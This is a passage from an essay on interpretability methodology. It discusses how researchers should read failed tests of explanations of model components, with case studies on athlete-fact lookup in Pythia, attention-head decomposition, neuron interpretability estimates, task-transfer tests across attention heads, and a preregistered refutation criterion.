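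More broadly, *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers that use causal language should list the assumptions behind the claim, test at least one of them, and state how the conclusion would change if a key assumption failed. For a failed prototype test, the list could start with statements 2 to 6 above.

### What the failure counts against

A poor fit is the strongest evidence against a published explanation when that explanation is specific. Suppose someone has written that a head sorts months into cold and warm and that later layers use only that distinction. This specifies the component, the inputs, the assignment rule and k = 2. The researcher can compute the two averages from the labels, so clustering can't be the cause of a poor fit. If both averages and exemplars fail as prototypes, the explanation is false as stated. A good fit with 12 prototypes would support a different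 explanation, perhaps that the head identifies the month. The weaker claim that the head encodes the distinction between cold and warm along with other information could still be true, but it needs its own test. An explanation that specifies neither the number of classes nor the inputs is much harder to refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretability claim has to be falsifiable before anyone can reliably correct it.

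It is much harder to settle whether the component categorises at all, because someone defending the idea can propose more classes, prototypes that add together, a class that occupies only part of the activation, or a class shared with other components. Each proposal can be tested, so repeated failures narrow the possibilities, but they never remove all of them. A successful description that doesn't use classes would be a better reason to give up on them than a low score alone. Suppose that 4,096 prototypes recover 60 per cent of the loss, while ten smoothly varying numbers recover 95 per cent, and the output changes steadily as each number moves across its range. That would be positive evidence that the component carries graded quantities.

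A poor fit is little evidence against interpretability in general. A component that places months on a line from coldest to warmest can be described accurately in one sentence, even though prototypes describe it badly. The same is true of a component that arranges its inputs in a circle or represents each as a sum of ten properties. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that two methods of explaining language models failed, largely because of untested assumptions and artefacts of the data and methods. These failures are evidence against the methods as people have used them, not against understanding the models in some other way.

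To draw a broader conclusion, researchers would need to survey many components, chosen before they saw any results, using several kinds of description and a positive control for each. Suppose a test always detects a particular kind of class. If 20 randomly chosen components all failed it, up to 14 per cent of components could still have classes of that kind, at the 95 per cent confidence level, and if only one component had been tested and failed, the upper limit would be 95 per cent.

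## How have researchers read failed tests of their own explanations?

Nobody seems to have published a case where they claimed that a component encodes a few classes, fitted prototypes to it, and found that the prototypes failed to reproduce its behaviour. The studies that reported low scores for Rumbelow's regions and for the frozen codebook networks each examined a method rather than testing an explanation of one component. The researchers in the cases below tested related claims by other means and, like someone with a poor prototype fit, had to decide how much of their explanation to give up.

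### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how the language model Pythia-2.8B recalls facts. The prompts looked like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. For two-token names, the team reduced the lookup to five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6. These layers receive the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and their output indicates the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

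The layers can't find the sport by adding up what each name suggests. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did. The layers have to respond to the combination, which a single neuron can do. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, then

max(Michael + Jordan − 1, 0)

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. The team's simplest hypothesis, single-step detokenization, was that many neurons each detect combinations like this directly from the raw names and write out everything the model knows about the athlete.

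If so, the five layers work in parallel, without relying on each other's outputs. To test this, the team took each pair of layers and replaced the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with its average value, leaving the earlier layer's other effects alone. The model's predictions became clearly worse, especially when the earlier layer was MLP 2.

The team considered this only weak evidence against the hypothesis, although it would have taken the opposite result as strong evidence for it. The reason is that a layer can depend on an earlier one in an uninteresting way. Suppose MLP 2 always adds a second copy of the surname. A neuron in MLP 3 can allow for this by computing

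max(Michael + 2 × Jordan − 2, 0)

which is again 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. This neuron still detects the combination in one step. But if one athlete in a hundred is called Jordan, replacing MLP 2's contribution with its average reduces the neuron's output for Michael Jordan from 1 to 0.01. The experiment would then show damage even though MLP 2 did nothing towards detecting the combination.

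Finding no damage can be stronger evidence for a hypothesis than finding damage is against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of finding no damage is 50 per cent if the hypothesis is roughly right and 5 per cent if it is wrong. Someone who starts at even odds would become 91 per cent confident in the hypothesis after finding no damage, but would still be 34 per cent confident after finding some.

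The team therefore tested other predictions. If the same neurons write out everything about an athlete, a neuron that matters for one fact should matter for the others. The team collected nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could reproduce, replaced each neuron's output in turn with its average, and compared the effects on different facts. The correlations were very low, except between the year he joined the NBA and the year of an Olympic appearance. This is evidence against the idea that the same neurons write out every fact, though each neuron could still write out a few.

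The third experiment was the most damaging. For any quantity E in the network, such as a neuron's average activation, the team defined

excess = E(Michael, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) − E(other, Jordan) + E(other, other)

The excess is 0 if the effects of the two names add up and 1 for the neuron in the first formula. If a neuron itself detects the combination, the excess should arise in its activation function, because its input is still a sum. For the neurons that most directly affected the predicted sport, the median share of the excess that arose in the activation function was about 23 per cent. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining. A second copy of the surname can't explain this result, because the neuron's input would still be a plain sum with an excess of 0.

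The team called this strong evidence against the hypothesis but warned that the experiment was complicated and involved many subjective choices. It also noted that some neurons only amplify information that earlier neurons have computed. Those neurons would fail the test even if the earlier ones worked in a single step, so a weaker version of the hypothesis could be true of part of the circuit.

### A hypothesis that became hard to refute

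The team next hypothesized that early layers scramble each full name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and that later layers look up the sport from that vector. If the strong form of this hypothesis were true, the early layers would treat famous and unknown names alike, and nobody could read the sport from their output. Both predictions failed. The MLPs produced longer vectors for known names than for unknown ones, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to read the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, though with a noticeable increase between layers 4 and 5.

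But the early layers did scramble the names to some extent. If a layer's output for a full name were the sum of one part for the first name and one for the last, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same vector as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLPs were 60 to 70 per cent of the way to breaking this equality completely. The team therefore kept a partial version of its explanation, in which early layers mostly scramble names but also carry some information about the sport. The team thought the evidence broadly supported this version but admitted that the claim was extremely hard to falsify.

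Researchers found a neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players. From each athlete's activation, they removed everything that lay in the span of the activations of about 1,500 other athletes. The neuron still picked out baseball players slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60. This seemed to show that the neuron used details specific to each athlete, as a lookup would. The researchers later realised that the result could be an illusion. If each baseball player's activation is a shared "baseball" direction plus noise, 1,500 noisy activations need not capture that direction exactly, so some of it can survive the removal.

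These failures ruled out two accounts of how the layers compute the sport. They did not affect the claim that the layers' output separates the three sports or the finding that the baseball neuron matters. Replacing that neuron's output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. More generally, a component can encode discrete classes even if every proposed account of how it computes them is wrong.

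The team said it had mostly failed at its ambitious goal of reverse-engineering the five layers. Its best guess was that the layers act as a lookup table with no further structure, though it could not rule such structure out. That guess goes well beyond the experiments, which rejected two mechanisms but did not exclude others. The team also mentioned a small artificial model that learned arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and said it was no easier to interpret even though the researchers had all its data. When a reader could not find this model in the series, the researchers explained that they had run several such experiments but left them out because the results were uniformly negative. These experiments most resembled a control, and without them readers could not judge how hard the team had looked.

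One of the researchers later described the project's results as fairly negative and took them as a reason to try other approaches to interpretability. A reader agreed that there may be no mechanism behind memorised facts, but hoped that the reasoning people most need to understand would not depend heavily on those facts. Another reader asked whether the five layers might be repeating the same calculation in different forms. A member of the team replied that cutting the connections between layers damaged the model. The fixed-copy explanation could also account for that damage, so the excess measurements would have been a better answer.

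### When researchers suspect the method

Researchers at Anthropic got messy results of a different kind and blamed their own training procedure. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described attempts to divide the work of an attention layer into simple units. Each attention head has a QK matrix, which determines where it attends, and an OV matrix, which determines what information it moves. The researchers suspected that a layer performs many more attention operations than it has heads, with each operation spread over several heads. They built a replacement layer with many more heads and trained it to reproduce the original layer's outputs, penalising complicated heads in the hope that each new head would perform one operation.

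They chose a penalty for each head of the form

(size of QK × size of OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where the size of a matrix is its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. We can see where the limits on β come from by letting every direction that a matrix uses add 1 to its size. Suppose the original layer follows two unrelated rules, each of which looks for one earlier token and moves one piece of information. Two separate heads cost 1 + 1 = 2, while a single head that follows both costs (2 × 2)^β, which is more than 2 if β is above ½. The penalty therefore favours separating the rules. An induction head might instead use N directions to find a match and M to copy what followed it, at a cost of (NM)^β. Splitting it into M heads that each copy one direction would cost M × N^β, which is more if β is below 1. The penalty therefore favours keeping this operation in one head.

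Some of the new heads followed simple rules, and some seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues thought the most likely cause was poor optimisation. They said the replacement layer was complicated and hard to run efficiently with many heads, and that they had many loss functions and settings to choose from but no clear measure for comparing the results.

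These are good reasons to expect poor optimisation, but they don't show that it caused the messy results. Showing that would take an improved training run with cleaner results, or a test on a layer whose operations the researchers already knew. The analysis of the penalty helps a little, because it suggests that the training objective rewarded the right solution in simple cases. But real attention may not divide into simple operations at all, which would also produce messy heads. The researchers said that the method could probably be made to work, though not easily, and moved to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem.

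The idea that operations are spread over several heads survived, and one of the simpler experiments supported it. The researchers trained a model to imitate an attention layer using features that could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they limited each feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

In another experiment, they used k-means to look for discrete groups. Some operations move a single piece of information, while induction can copy many kinds. The researchers expected features belonging to the same operation to rely on the same heads. If there were two distinct kinds of operation, clustering the features by the heads they used should produce many small clusters and a few large ones. Instead, the cluster sizes followed a smooth curve over a very wide range of k.

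Here too the researchers considered whether their method was at fault, since they had studied only one layer and operations that extend over several layers might have blurred the clusters. But when they repeated the analysis on features from two layers together, the curve looked much the same. This negative result is more convincing than the one for the replacement layer because the researchers tested the assumption they suspected. It is evidence against two distinct sizes of operation but not against clusters in general, since many of the clusters had a recognisable meaning. The researchers did not report checking whether k-means would reveal two known groups planted in the data, and they asked readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

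Researchers sometimes blame a failed explanation on their methods only years later. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, and argued that bad tools and a failure of imagination had made networks look so opaque. One of his examples was a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had often cited as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata proposed that it detects pointed objects, and noted that it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

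The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent does not measure how much the old tools missed, because having one main meaning may be an easier standard to meet than the one used for the earlier figure. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi makes a similar objection to comparing the 1.7 per cent with Cammarata's estimate of about 90 per cent for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete account of a neuron, even if they could explain part of what it does. Still, the pointed-objects example shows that a component can seem to mix unrelated classes because researchers have been looking for the wrong ones.

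### Passing three tests and failing a fourth

A failure is easier to interpret when the same component has passed other tests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for attention heads that carry the operation a prompt asks for, such as addition, in a form that would work in another prompt. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions, and five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It applied four tests:

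1. *Necessity.* Set a head's output to zero and check whether this damages one kind of prompt more than the others.
2. *Decodability.* Average the head's activations for each kind of task, and check whether the nearest average identifies the task.
3. *Repair.* Set the head's output to zero, put the original activation back at the tokens of the prompt, and measure what share of the damage disappears.
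4. *Transfer.* Put the head's activation from an addition prompt into a similar subtraction prompt, and check whether the model now adds.

Quirke ran the first test on 18 combinations of a model and a kind of prompt, including factual questions as a comparison. In 13 of them, removing a set of five heads mainly harmed performance on the intended kind of prompt. Matching the selected heads' activations to the nearest average identified the kind of prompt 76 to 93 per cent of the time. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved computation. The table shows some of the heads that passed the first three tests.

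| Model and prompts | Head | Damage repaired | Effect of transfer on the source prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the answer to the prompt that supplied the activation. For the Qwen head, an activation from an addition prompt raised this log-probability by 1.209, making the answer about 3.4 times as likely. The increase was slightly larger in the control, where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target. The head therefore transferred something about the source prompt, but not specifically its operation.

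The control is also a within-class swap, because both prompts require the same operation. The change of 1.338 is therefore evidence against the claim that this head conveys only the operation. The head may still convey the operation along with other information.

The first three results help narrow down why transfer failed. If a head had failed all four tests, the simplest explanation would be that Quirke had chosen the wrong head. Passing the necessity test makes that less likely, and passing the decodability test shows that the activation contains information about the task. The repair test shows that inserting an activation at these tokens can restore the model's behaviour. Transfer might still have failed for other reasons. For example, the activation might work only alongside the rest of its own prompt, the operation might be spread over several components, or the transfer test might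 have been unable to detect the operation even if it was there.

Quirke tried to rule out the last possibility with positive controls, but succeeded only in part. In Qwen, adding a vector known to convey a task raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent on prompts that left the task unspecified. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, a case closer to what the transfer test requires. Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract. One stored the operation compactly in its residual stream, and changing that part of the activation made the model switch operations 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control. The other two did not store the operation this way, so Quirke could not use them to check whether the method would have found it.

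Neither control involved moving the output of an attention head in a large model against an explicit instruction. Quirke therefore concluded only that the first three kinds of evidence don't establish a reusable operation, not that the models lack one. The evidence still supports the narrower claims that these heads matter for the task, that they contain readable information about it, and that restoring them repairs the damage from removing them.

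A further experiment supports a more precise negative claim. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form (a ± b) × c and added a vector to its residual stream that should have switched the inner operation between addition and subtraction. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate extends to 10.9 per cent, well below the 30 per cent effect that Quirke had decided in advance to look for. The result in one direction is weaker evidence because the added vector barely affected the model. An attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama failed its preliminary checks, and Quirke counted it neither for nor against the claim.

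### Deciding in advance what counts as a refutation

Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, made this kind of decision before seeing the main results. The study, published by Goodfire, is about methods that split a network's weights into many small pieces and then group them into mechanisms. These methods usually group pieces that matter on the same inputs, which Mayner calls coactivation. Mayner predicted that Fisher cosine, a measure that compares the pieces' effects on the output, would work better.

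Under the plan, the prediction would count as refuted only if Fisher cosine failed where coactivation worked, meaning that coactivation distinguished pairs of pieces in the same mechanism from other pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.60. Without this condition, a low score for Fisher cosine might only mean that the mechanisms were impossible to recover from these networks.

On 20 small networks with known mechanisms, coactivation had an AUROC of 0.997. It scored 0.99 for recovering the groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while Fisher cosine scored −0.01. The mechanisms were clearly recoverable, so the failure was due to Fisher cosine, and Mayner accepted the refutation. The refutation did not extend to every gradient-based method, since two others scored above 0.2.

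The same condition also kept Mayner from claiming a success. On 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and coactivation scored about 0. But coactivation's AUROC was only 0.47, so Mayner took the result as a sign that Fisher cosine can help in some artificial cases, not as an improvement over a working method. For a language model with 67 million parameters, the plan required data from separate documents for fitting and testing, but the dataset did not record which document each passage came from, so Mayner gave no verdict on the original question. Under a second plan, fixed before its test results were known, Mayner tested whether two other gradient-based measures would group the model's pieces better than coactivation, and both did worse.
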